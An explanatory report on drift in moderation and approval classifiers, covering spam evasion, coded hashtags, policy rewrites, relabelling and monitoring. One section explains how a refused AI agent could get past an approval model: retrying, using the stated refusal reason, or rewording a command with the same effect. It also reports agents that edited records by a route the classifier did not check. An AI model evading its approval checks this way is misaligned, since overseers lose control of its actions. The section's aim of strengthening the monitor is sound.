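If the cheapest solution costs less than G, the adversary sends the altered message. Otherwise it sends the original.

The classifier can work out the same solution. When a message x′ arrives, it asks which pieces of spam the adversary would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

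P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the adversary would send as x′

The corresponding probability for good mail stays the same, because ordinary senders don't try to get around the filter. The classifier then compares the two probabilities as usual.

#### A small example

Suppose each point of score doubles the odds that a message is spam, and half of all mail is spam, so a score of 0 means even odds. An advertisement contains "prize" (3 points), "claim" (2) and "now" (1), and its total of 6 means odds of 64:1. The operator considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, so the filter blocks any message with odds above 4:1, which is a score of 2. To get the advertisement through, the spammer has to remove 4 points.

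Misspelling "prize" removes 3 points from the message's spam score but loses the spammer 4 units, because readers trust the advertisement less. Adding "agenda" removes 2 points, and adding "minutes" or "attached" removes 1 point each. Each added word loses the spammer 1 unit. The spammer can get past the filter with the smallest loss, 3 units, by adding all three words. This is worth doing if a delivered message earns the spammer 5 units. If it earns only 2, the spammer sends the original and the filter blocks it.

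Now suppose the filter expects the following numbers of each version in a large sample of mail.

| Version | Spam and good mail, no disguise | Spam and good mail, after the spammer adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Original three words | 640 spam, 10 good | 0 spam, 10 good |
| With the three added words | 4 spam, 1 good | 644 spam, 1 good |

The ordinary filter uses the middle column, so it lets the disguised version through at 4:1. The adversary-aware filter uses the last column and blocks it at 644:1. It also lets the original version through, because a sensible spammer would no longer send it. As a result, ten good messages are no longer blocked, but neither is the original spam if a careless spammer still sends it.

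#### The experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 pieces of spam. The simulated spammer could make up to 20 changes per message. In one variant it paid by the length of the added words, and in another it could only replace words with synonyms. These are the results when a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss:

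| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 of 481 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter wrongly blocked two good messages in every test. The adversary-aware filter blocked one in the synonym test and none in the others. It made fewer mistakes because, as the example illustrates, only honest senders still use the undisguised forms when spammers disguise everything.

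These results depend on the assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows every word score, the filter starts with training data nobody has tampered with, and the spammer doesn't know that the filter has adapted. Lowd and Meek call this combination unrealistic. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), they drop the assumption of perfect knowledge and study how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to evade it.

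Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer adapting to the latest filter each time. When false alarms carried a very high penalty, the two sides never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added innocent words, and the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then stopped using them, so they no longer indicated spam, and in the next round the spammer went back to them. This is a form of recurring drift whose timing depends on the filter's own updates.

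### Why methods for ordinary drift are not enough

Methods for ordinary concept drift allow the data to change over time, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that they do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. If a filter mishandles Christmas offers, an operator can train it on recent ones, and shops won't rewrite their offers in response. But if the operator raises the score of a word that spammers use, the spammers have a reason to drop it, so the update that repairs the filter also prompts the next change in spam.

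Past mail is a poor guide to how a filter update will perform, because spammers wrote it to get past earlier filters. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that some techniques worked well on a broad range of historical mail at Hotmail, but that spammers adapted within a week of the techniques' release.

Dalvi and colleagues compared the two kinds of change. Setting aside the difference in base rates, filters trained on the linguistics collection did only marginally worse on a collection of emails about conferences and jobs than filters trained on that second collection. Yet adding up to twenty words per message was enough to get every piece of spam past the ordinary filter. The apparent difference between new data and the training data is therefore a poor measure of how much the new data will harm a filter's performance.

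Ordinary retraining can still help, despite their argument. Lowd and Meek found that retraining on disguised spam brought both filters back to roughly their original performance, as long as the operator could retrain faster than spammers found new words. It is also unclear whether spam became harder to catch over the years. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman found that the age of the mail made no material difference to performance in public tests that ran old and new filters on old and new mail. They suggest that spammers may have rotated through the same techniques, much like the simulated spammer that kept returning to the same words.

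### Coded spellings on social platforms

Around April 2012, Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users began to misspell them. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2.4 million public posts from 2011 to 2014, using data collected for an earlier study, *Thyghgapp* (2016). It found 672 variant spellings of 17 hashtags that Instagram had banned or put behind a warning.

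The researchers measured how far a variant had moved from the original hashtag by counting the letters inserted, deleted or replaced, with each change counting as one step. The second hashtag in the study's title is one step from the original, and the third is two. Variants became more common over time, especially those three or four steps away. About half of the posts contained a variant and none of the original hashtags, but that share may be too high because the researchers often could not search for banned hashtags directly.

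Variants grew rapidly on Instagram but not on Twitter over the same period, which suggests that the ban played a part. But evading the ban was probably not the only motive. Posts with more distant variants received more likes, and the people who used them most were newcomers, particularly those who later stayed in the community for a long time. An unusual spelling may have shown that someone belonged. The number of changed letters is also only a rough measure of disguise, since several of the most common variants three or four changes from the original were a group's name with digits added.

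Here, adversarial drift occurred without a spammer running tests. Most newcomers didn't need to find out what Instagram blocked, because they could copy spellings from visible posts, which had already got past the ban. Their copying spread the variants that the filter had missed.

A disguised message is useful only if people can understand it, which limits how heavy the disguise can be. Algospeak is wording chosen to get past automated moderation, such as altered spellings or euphemisms. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this limit with 700 examples of disguised language about Covid-19 misinformation, at five levels of disguise. Across seven large language models, heavier disguise made the content harder to detect but also harder to understand. In the game's terms, each further change raises the cost W. The study used language models in place of human readers, and people who already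 know a code may understand much heavier disguises.

Users can also stop relying on text. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes content that conveys its meaning through images and sounds that insiders recognise, so banning particular words has little effect. Some of the change in this content is ordinary drift rather than evasion. For example, images of Korean pop stars have been associated with pro-eating disorder content more often since the early 2020s. A classifier that learned this association too strongly could block fans who are not trying to evade it.

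### What a refused agent has in common with a spammer

Spammers could adapt because they could try repeatedly, they could see the filter's verdicts, and changing a message cost less than a delivered one earned. All three conditions hold to some degree for an AI agent that is allowed to try again after a refusal, even if it is only trying to finish its task.

An agent in auto mode differs from a spammer most in how many attempts it gets. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers needed thousands of test messages, while auto mode hands the decision to a person after a few blocked actions. A company may run thousands of sessions, but together they amount to a search for ways past the approval model only if something carries over between them, such as a shared file of notes on which commands worked, or training on the model's verdicts.

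The agent, however, can learn more from a verdict than spammers usually could. Gmail did not show its users even a numerical score, whereas auto mode gives the agent a written reason for a refusal. The reason helps the agent find a safer method, but it also identifies the part of the action that led the approval model to refuse it, so the agent may learn as much from one refusal as a spammer would from many tests.

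An agent can also change its methods with less loss of effectiveness than a spammer can. A heavily disguised advertisement loses readers, but a computer runs a convoluted command as reliably as a plain one. The same deletion can often be written as a single command, a short script or a direct edit to a file. When agents edited records directly in the tests by Ji and colleagues, nobody had told them to avoid the classifier. They happened to reach the same result by a method it didn't check.

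Even harmless persistence can raise the miss rate. Suppose an approval model misses 17% of overeager actions, and an agent makes up to three attempts, rewriting the action after each refusal. If each verdict were independent, the chance that one version passes would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real verdicts on similar actions are not independent, so the increase could be much smaller. It could also be larger if the agent uses the stated reason to remove exactly what triggered the refusal while leaving the harm in place.

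Many retries really are safer, so an approval that follows a refusal is not necessarily a sign of trouble. To tell whether it is, an operator has to compare what the two actions would do. If the refused command and the approved one would delete the same files, at least one of the verdicts was wrong, unless the user gave permission in between. Spam filters used evidence that was hard to change, such as the sender's network address. For an agent's actions, the nearest equivalent is probably the effect. *Shall We Approve?* proposes giving the approval model a report of a command's effects. This makes the model harder to get past by rewording alone, because the reworded command would still delete the same files.

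## When the rules change and old labels become wrong

A rule change can make a platform's classifier wrong overnight, even if what people post stays the same. If the platform starts to allow something it used to remove, its earlier removals of that kind become wrong labels, and a classifier trained on them keeps enforcing the old rule. This is real drift, and the platform can't detect it by monitoring incoming posts, but it knows the date of the change because it wrote the new rule.

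### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and renamed them "hateful conduct" rules. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, compares the old and new texts. The new text expressly lets users allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, and argue for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender. Meta also removed several bans, including those on calls to expel certain groups or to exclude people from sports or toilets by sex or gender.

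A classifier trained on Meta's decisions from 2024 would have learned to remove a post arguing that women should not serve in the army. In January 2025, Meta's rules began to allow the same post. The labels for other policies, such as the one on adult nudity, were still as accurate as before.

Some of the new permissions depend on context. Meta now allows insulting language about sex or gender when people are discussing political or religious topics, such as immigration or transgender rights. A classifier that receives a comment without the surrounding discussion may lack the information to apply this rule, however many new labels it is trained on.

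Comparing the two texts can show where verdicts may have changed, but it can't confirm that they did. Schneider lists a slur that compares Black people to farm equipment among the content Meta had newly allowed, but The Independent found that Meta had moved the ban on it to a different bullet point. The newspaper also noted that the public text only summarises the far more detailed rules that moderators follow, so a line can be removed from the summary while the ban remains in force.

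Meta announced changes in enforcement on the same day. Its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and serious violations, wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones, and require more confidence before removing anything. These changes don't make correct labels wrong, but they change what can be inferred when a post isn't removed. Before January, a post that had stayed up for a month had probably passed some automatic check, whereas afterwards a mildly abusive post may stay up because nobody reported it. An operator that used "not removed" as a label for good content would train its next classifier to allow such posts.

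In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure. A hasty announcement means that the new rule takes effect before the people who maintain classifiers have any labels for it.

### A small change that ruins one category

Suppose a model matches the old labels on every item in a stream of 100,000. A new rule then reverses the correct verdict on 4% of the items, all of them in a category that makes up 5% of the stream.

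| | Items | Verdicts still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected category | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 95,000 | 100% |
| Whole stream | 100,000 | 96,000 | 96% |

An operator who tracks only overall accuracy sees it drop by four percentage points and may dismiss the change as noise. But in the affected category, the model is wrong four times out of five, which is worse than random guessing.

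The harm depends on whether the new rule is looser or stricter. Suppose the old model blocks exactly the 6,000 items that the old rule forbids. If the new rule allows 4,000 of them, two thirds of the model's blocks become false alarms, though it still catches everything that is bad. If the new rule instead forbids 4,000 items that used to be fine, every block is still right, but the model misses 4,000 of the 10,000 bad items. People whose posts are wrongly removed can appeal, whereas misses come to light only if somebody looks for them or complains.

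### Finding and replacing the wrong labels

To be able to repair labels after a rule change, an operator needs to store the policy version with each label when it is made, meaning the dated text the reviewer used to decide. For a company like Meta, that text has to include the internal guidance as well as the public summary. It also helps to store which rule the reviewer applied. If a record contains only the word "removed", the operator has to search all removals to find those that depended on a deleted line of the policy.

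Each item needs its own date, because it may be older than the rule used to review it. In a decision on two posts relating to apartheid, the Oversight Board considered both the rules in force at the time of posting and the January update, and reached the same outcome under each. Items with the same outcome under both versions can stay in the training set. Where the outcomes differ, the old verdict may have been fair to the user but still be the wrong example for training a classifier that will be applied to future posts.

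Next, the operator has to find the past decisions that the new rule affects. When a rule becomes more lenient, the candidates are past removals that cite it. When a rule becomes stricter, they are past approvals, which usually cite no rule. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that works for both. Moderators collect example posts that the new rule concerns. A model converts each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the nearest past cases. A keyword search for the groups or subjects involved finds others. Moderators then inspect the results, correct the labels and save a dated list of their changes.

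Relabelling everything usually costs too much, so reviewers judge a sample from each suspected category under the new rules, without seeing the old verdicts. The operator should sample each category separately because, in the example, a random sample of 100 items from the whole stream would contain only about five from the affected category. If none of 100 verdicts in a category changes, the true share of reversed verdicts is probably below 3%, and the old labels can stay. If 80 change, reviewers have to relabel the category or the operator has to drop it from the training data, because flipping the old labels would leave about a fifth of them wrong.

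Dropping all the old data would discard the 96% of labels that are still right, but if the affected labels stay in, new ones take a long time to outnumber them. If an operator trains on the latest twelve months of labels, and they arrive at a steady rate, then a month after the change eleven in twelve labels for a reversed type of post still follow the old rule. A well-calibrated model would score such a post at about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, it would keep blocking these posts until six months after the change.

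Labels removed from the training set are still worth archiving with their policy version. The operator may need them to explain an old decision, and a later revision can restore an old rule.

### Reviewers change their criteria too

The policy version records changes in the text, but reviewers also change how they apply a text that stays the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In its study, nine practitioners used a tool that turns people's criteria and grades into automatic checks of a language model's output. The model had to list well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Two participants at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted their criteria in this way, and the same five wanted to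 add criteria for faults they had not foreseen.

One participant twice gave an answer a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Labels like these reflect a standard the reviewer no longer holds, and nobody could tell this from the data alone.

The participants had at most 40 minutes and were making up their own criteria, so they probably revised them more than trained moderators would. *Who Validates the Validators?* nevertheless argues that more time probably would not have settled the criteria, because they depended on which answers people saw. Replacing the model that produces the answers could lead people to revise their criteria again. A team that switches to a new coding agent should therefore expect its reviewers to change which actions they consider acceptable.

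Written criteria don't always prevent grading mistakes. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers received written criteria but still confused correctness with depth, and relevance with agreement, over two rounds of grading.

Having annotators label some items twice without telling them gives a rough measure of the problem. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, did this with 80 items for each of two annotators. One gave the same label both times to 61 items and the other to 67. The second annotator also labelled items from 2026 papers "annoying" more often in a later batch (10.0%) than in an earlier one (5.6%). The rate was flat within each batch, and the annotator had labelled the batches on different days.

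The two annotators changed 24% and 16% of their labels although no rule had changed, so if relabelling under a new policy changes 20% of the verdicts in a category, the policy may not affect that category at all. The operator can check by mixing in items from a category that the new rule doesn't concern. If reviewers reverse 18% of those and 80% of the suspected ones, the rule made the difference. The direction of the changes also helps, because inconsistency tends to move labels both ways, while a more lenient rule should mostly turn "bad" into "good".

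Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, designed an experiment around this kind of control. They asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas, then a second set of seven a few weeks later (typically 23 days). Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a person and was the same both times, but participants weren't told this. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the system's selection of ideas to the first round of ratings. The tuned system seemed to choose better ideas, but the improvement disappeared once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea.

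The experiment is stronger evidence that individuals rated inconsistently than that their ratings shifted together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the repeated idea gained 0.44 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have moved. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. The weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed the same. An approval model tuned to one month's verdicts could show a similar false improvement, and repeating a few actions in each round of review would expose it.

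### Retrain, rewrite the prompt or relabel a library

Once an operator knows which verdicts have changed, it has to make the classifier apply the new standard. Moderation classifiers, like approval models, are usually either trained on past verdicts or given a written policy. Lu and colleagues propose a third design, in which the standard is a set of decided cases that moderators can relabel one by one.

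#### Policy in the prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes content moderation's move from classifiers trained on labelled data to language models that receive the policy as part of their instructions. Auto mode and Auto-review use the same design.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models built for this purpose. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI trained them to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where an explained verdict matters more than speed. A brand-new rule usually has too few examples.

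The larger model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of bad items caught, was 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation test, compared with 80.4% for the general model it was based on. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and warned that the new models can be slow and use a lot of computing power. A harder test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. These tests measure how well a model follows a fixed policy text, so they don't show whether its verdicts change when the text changes.

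Language models may not always follow a platform's updated rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the model's supplier has its own instructions, which take priority, and that the model is supposed to follow the platform's rule only where the two agree. If a platform relaxes its rules on insults, the model may keep flagging them because its supplier considers them hateful. Prompts also often contain examples of permitted and forbidden content, and if the operator edits the rule but forgets the examples, the prompt contradicts itself.

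#### A library of decided cases

Lu and colleagues work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company that runs the social platform RedNote. Their system, CaseLaw, handles a post in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts the most suspicious passages from the post's text, images and sound, and adds a summary of its main claim, its topic and its manner of expression.
2. A second model turns this record into an embedding.
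3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library that moderators have labelled.
4. Each case that is similar enough votes for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person.

How similar a post must be for a case to count varies from case to case. The limit is stricter for a case whose risk is only implied, so that it doesn't count against harmless posts that merely resemble it. When the policy changes, the two models stay the same. Moderators relabel the affected cases, and the next vote uses the new labels.

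The test used 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Lu and colleagues then introduced four exemptions, including ones for factual discussion of one individual and for legal information unconnected to current controversies. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not the posts themselves. The table shows the share of posts each method classified correctly at each risk level, averaged over the four levels. The last column is a rough estimate of what each method would have scored if it had kept applying the old policy, assuming its errors were spread evenly over the wrong levels.

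| Method | Old policy | New policy | Estimate with no adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with relabelled cases | 83.9% | 82.8% | 68% |
| Class-RAG, a trained model that also retrieves cases | 78.6% | 66.1% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 76.6% | 65.6% | 63% |
| Language model with old examples | 64.9% | 53.8% | 54% |
| Language model with policy information only | 49.8% | 46.1% | 43% |

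CaseLaw clearly adapted. The others scored within about three points of a model that had learned nothing about the exemptions, and the one whose examples Lu and colleagues deliberately left unchanged scored almost the same as such a model. The paper does not make clear whether the fine-tuned model received revised labels or whether the policy information in the prompts included the exemptions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relabelling cases works, but weak evidence that it works better than retraining on the same new labels. If the last model in the table did receive the exemptions, it largely failed to apply them.

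CaseLaw's advantage also depended on human work. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed a new label. The benchmark supplied these labels, but on a live platform moderators would have to find the cases first, and any they missed would still count towards the old rule. CaseLaw's performance also declined where it matters most, which the average does not show. The share of high-risk posts it recognised fell from 90.1% to 83.8%.

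CaseLaw's average F1 rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases in its library to 83.8% with 40,000. An uneven library lowered F1 nearly as much as a small one. F1 dropped to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and it dropped about as far when three quarters of the cases were near-duplicates. A policy change can unbalance a library, because a set of exemptions moves many cases to "safe" at once.

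The fixed extraction step also limits which rule changes relabelling can handle. NoteCap records what a post claims and how it is expressed. If a new rule depended on whether someone had paid to promote the post, relabelling would not help until NoteCap recorded that too.

#### Testing for the old standard

An operator can test whether any of these designs still applies the old standard. On the relabelled sample, the updated classifier should reverse its verdict on items whose correct answer changed and keep it on the others. In the worked example, about 80% of verdicts in the affected category should change. If only 30% do, the classifier is still applying the old rule to most of the reversed items, regardless of its prompt.

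*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a related measure for graders that score by written criteria:

drift = 1 − correlation(scores now, scores at the start)

Both sets of scores cover the same items and the same criterion. The survey uses the measure to detect when a grader starts applying an unchanged text differently, as can happen when developers update the grader. In that case, the operator wants a result near zero. After a deliberate rule change, however, a result near zero for the changed criterion is a warning sign that the new text has had little effect.

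### A dated change of standard for an approval model

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists further changes: an updated chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail, new guidance on using context, different defaults, and the removal of much of the detailed style advice.

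Auto-review has its own policy, so this example uses a hypothetical team whose reviewers judge a coding agent by the Model Spec. The team's approval model learned from their verdicts up to October. Each version of the Spec has a date, which the team can use as its policy version.

Most of the old verdicts should still be correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions. But three of the changes he describes could reverse verdicts on an agent's actions.

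Users can now override the duty to control and report side effects, which used to be a root-level rule that they could not override. If a user told the agent to restart a server and not to worry about the jobs this would interrupt, a reviewer who refused the restart in September might have to approve it in November. Mowshowitz mentions that Claude Opus, when he asked it, saw no practical difference. The team could settle whether the change matters for its own labels by relabelling a sample of such refusals.

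A root-level instruction now requires models to treat side effects as real unless someone has explicitly said otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Reviewers may have earlier approved a command that also wiped a database because the database looked like a practice copy. Under the new instruction, that resemblance no longer justifies approval.

The Spec also has a new note against getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. If an agent that is barred from publishing code asks a second agent to do it, the second agent's command can look harmless by itself. The approval model can judge the command correctly only if its input includes who requested it and what the first agent was forbidden to do.

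The side-effects change makes the standard more lenient, so the team should look for wrong labels among its refusals. The other two changes make it stricter, so the wrong labels there are among the approvals. If approvals outnumber refusals as heavily as they do in Auto-review, reading them all would take far too long. The team would do better to write a few example actions for each new rule and search for similar ones, as Lu and colleagues do. The team can drop verdicts that enforced only the retired style advice. If it still wants that style, it can keep those verdicts but needs to add a rule for the style.

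The Spec's published examples are probably a poor test of whether an approval model has learned the revision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases, so a model that had never received the revision would probably pass them. The team needs examples for which the old and new text give different verdicts, and its relabelled sample is the best place to find them.

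If the team's approval model is a recent OpenAI model that reads the Spec in its prompt, updating the text may not be enough. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision and says it is exploring new training methods. Until OpenAI releases a model trained on the new Spec, the prompt and the model's training may conflict. When it does, the team's verdicts may shift again, even if nobody has edited the policy. The team should therefore record both the model version and the policy version with each decision, and rerun the same sample when either changes.

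## Measuring decay before complaints reveal it

A team that edits its policy or replaces its model knows when to look for wrong verdicts. Most other drift has no known start date, and complaints are a slow and unreliable way to discover it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, found that user reports on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, correlate only weakly with how often people see rule-breaking content. Some users don't report such content because they had sought it out.

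To catch decay before users complain, an operator can first test the model on data newer than its training data. The operator can then watch live traffic for warning signs and have people check a sample of the model's decisions.

### Testing on later data

Developers often shuffle their labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. With this random split, the training and test data come from the same weeks and share the same news stories, slang and tricks. After release, the model has to judge items from later weeks. A time-ordered split imitates this by training on everything before a certain date and testing on what came later. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the two splits measure different things, and only the time-ordered split measures what matters in use. No split can reveal drift in data collected at a single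 moment.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured how much a random split overstates a model's performance. A large German newspaper gave them 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020, of which moderators had rejected about 6.5%. They trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments and tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. One, trained only on comments from before those months, scored an F1 of 0.590. The other, trained on comments from the whole period, scored 0.632. An ordinary random split might overstate performance more, since only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months.

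The older classifier's F1 fell from 0.655 in the first test month to 0.473 in the last, but staleness probably explains only part of the drop. F1 also depends on the mix of accepted and rejected comments, and the other classifier's F1 fell too, from 0.693 to 0.572. The monthly recall figures appear to average the recall for accepted comments and the recall for rejected comments, so a change in the mix shouldn't affect them. The older classifier's recall was 3 percentage points below the other's in November 2019 and 6 points below in June 2020.

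In a second test, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on comments written after the training block, but little or not at all on earlier ones, probably because news vocabulary accumulates. Commenters in 2020 still mentioned the stories of 2019, but those writing in early 2019 couldn't have mentioned Covid-19. The word "corona" occurred 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in the next two months.

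*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random and time-ordered splits on five collections of social media posts. The table shows the results for the best model on each collection.

| Collection | Time covered | F1, random split | F1, time-ordered | Abusive posts caught, random split | Abusive posts caught, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
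| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 87.6 | 74.7 | 84.0% | 40.2% |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 50.4% | 31.4% |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 55.0% | 42.4% |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 92.1 | 91.4 | 83.8% | 77.4% |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 64.2% | 74.8% |

The overall score can hide a large rise in misses. On the Spanish posts, F1 fell by less than one point while the share of abusive posts caught fell by almost 13 points.

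The largest drop is partly due to how researchers collected the posts. One of their search terms was the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, and many of the later abusive tweets insulted its contestants by name. The annotators knew the show and recognised the insults as sexist, but the model had no examples linking those names to abuse. When Jin and colleagues removed words tied to particular topics, the gap between the two splits shrank from 12.9 to 9.7 F1 points. The Chinese collection came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", and its abusive posts contained few references to particular events. That may be why eight years made so little difference, and it suggests that how fast topics change matters more than how much time passes.

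#### Language models and fixed tests

It is less clear how much this affects large language models. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models classified Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022.

Most of this fall probably comes from a change in the base rate, the share of posts that are hateful. One small model in the test never identified a hateful post, apparently because it labelled everything as respectful. Such a model's F1 on non-hateful posts depends only on the base rate, and its scores imply that about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and about 29% in 2022. At those base rates, GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false alarm rate rose from roughly 31% to 36%.

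A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair are identical except that the second replaces one word with a recently coined synonym. The verdict should be the same for both, but GPT-4o's verdicts differed in 9.4% of the pairs, and those of six of the 20 models differed in more than 10%.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ran the models on four established hate-speech tests with fixed content. The models' ranking on these tests did not predict their ranking in the two experiments, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.19. Every 90% confidence interval included zero, so this is weak evidence that models with good scores on fixed tests do worse on changing language. The results do suggest that such scores help little in choosing a model that will keep working.

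#### The same test for an approval model

A team whose approval model learns from past verdicts can sort those verdicts by date, train on everything up to the end of June, and test separately on July, August and September. It should record misses and false alarms separately for each month. It then moves the cutoff forward by a month and repeats the test. *Drift Happens* (2026) arranges such results in a grid of training cutoffs and test periods, which shows how performance declines as the gap between them widens.

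If the approval model applies a written policy, the examples developers used to tune its instructions function like training data, so a fair test uses cases from after the last edit to those instructions. The team should also rescore cases from earlier months with the current model instead of relying on saved scores. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API changed enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of the models researchers were comparing.

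### Warning signals that need no labels

Labels arrive late, so a time-ordered test can't cover the last few weeks. For that period, an operator can compare recent traffic with an earlier reference batch.

The simplest method compares inputs, such as how often each word or command occurs. It detects new topics and tools, including harmless ones. It misses any change in which answers are correct for the same inputs, and a rare but dangerous kind of item can double in frequency without noticeably affecting the overall measurement.

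Score distributions are more closely related to the model's decisions. If many more items score near the threshold, the model is probably receiving cases unlike those in its training data. But score distributions can miss errors the model makes confidently, such as when a well-disguised piece of spam gets the same low score as an ordinary email.

A third signal is disagreement between classifiers. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues, 2009) tested it on spam blogs, which combine copied text with advertisements or links to raise a site's rank in search engines. Each classifier used different evidence, such as a blog's text, its formatting tags or its outgoing links. If a spammer changes only the text, the text classifier starts to disagree with the others. The text and tag classifiers agreed on 76% of blogs from 2005 but, without retraining, on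 only 69.5% of blogs from 2006. The researchers used such drops to trigger retraining. Some of the drop may come from a change of source, because the 2005 blogs had already passed a search engine's filters and the 2006 blogs had not.

Chinavle and colleagues warn that classifiers can agree and all be wrong. This risk is serious for approval models because two language models from the same supplier, given the same policy and command, are likely to miss the same problems. A second model that judges a report of the command's effects would be closer to the spam-blog design, because it would use different evidence.

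#### DriftGuard's monitors for specific harms

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks specific harms as well as overall measures, because a change in one kind of abuse can disappear in an average. The system compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch on seven measures, any one of which can set off an alarm. Overall text drift is the distance between the two batches' frequencies of short letter sequences. It is 0 for identical batches and sets off an alarm above 0.30. An alarm also goes off if the share of comments that attack people's identity, or the share that are toxic but missed, rises by more than half a percentage point.

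In the first of two tests, a classifier trained on earlier material from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites, labeled comments from 2017. In the second, a classifier trained on a different collection labeled DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to expose classifiers' weaknesses.

| Measure | Needs human labels | Change on later Civil Comments | Change on DynaHate |
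|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text drift | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Model's uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Mean toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share flagged as toxic | No | −0.1 points | +16.5 points (alarm) |
| Share attacking identity | Yes | +3.3 points (alarm) | not available |
| Mean identity-attack score | Yes | +0.031 (alarm) | not available |
| Share toxic but missed | Yes | +1.2 points (alarm) | +13.1 points (alarm) |

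On the later Civil Comments data, misses rose while all four label-free measures barely changed. The three alarms came from measures that use human labels, which an operator wouldn't yet have for live traffic. Xin and colleagues suggested substitutes such as delayed reviews, disagreement between models and lists of high-risk words, but did not test them in live use.

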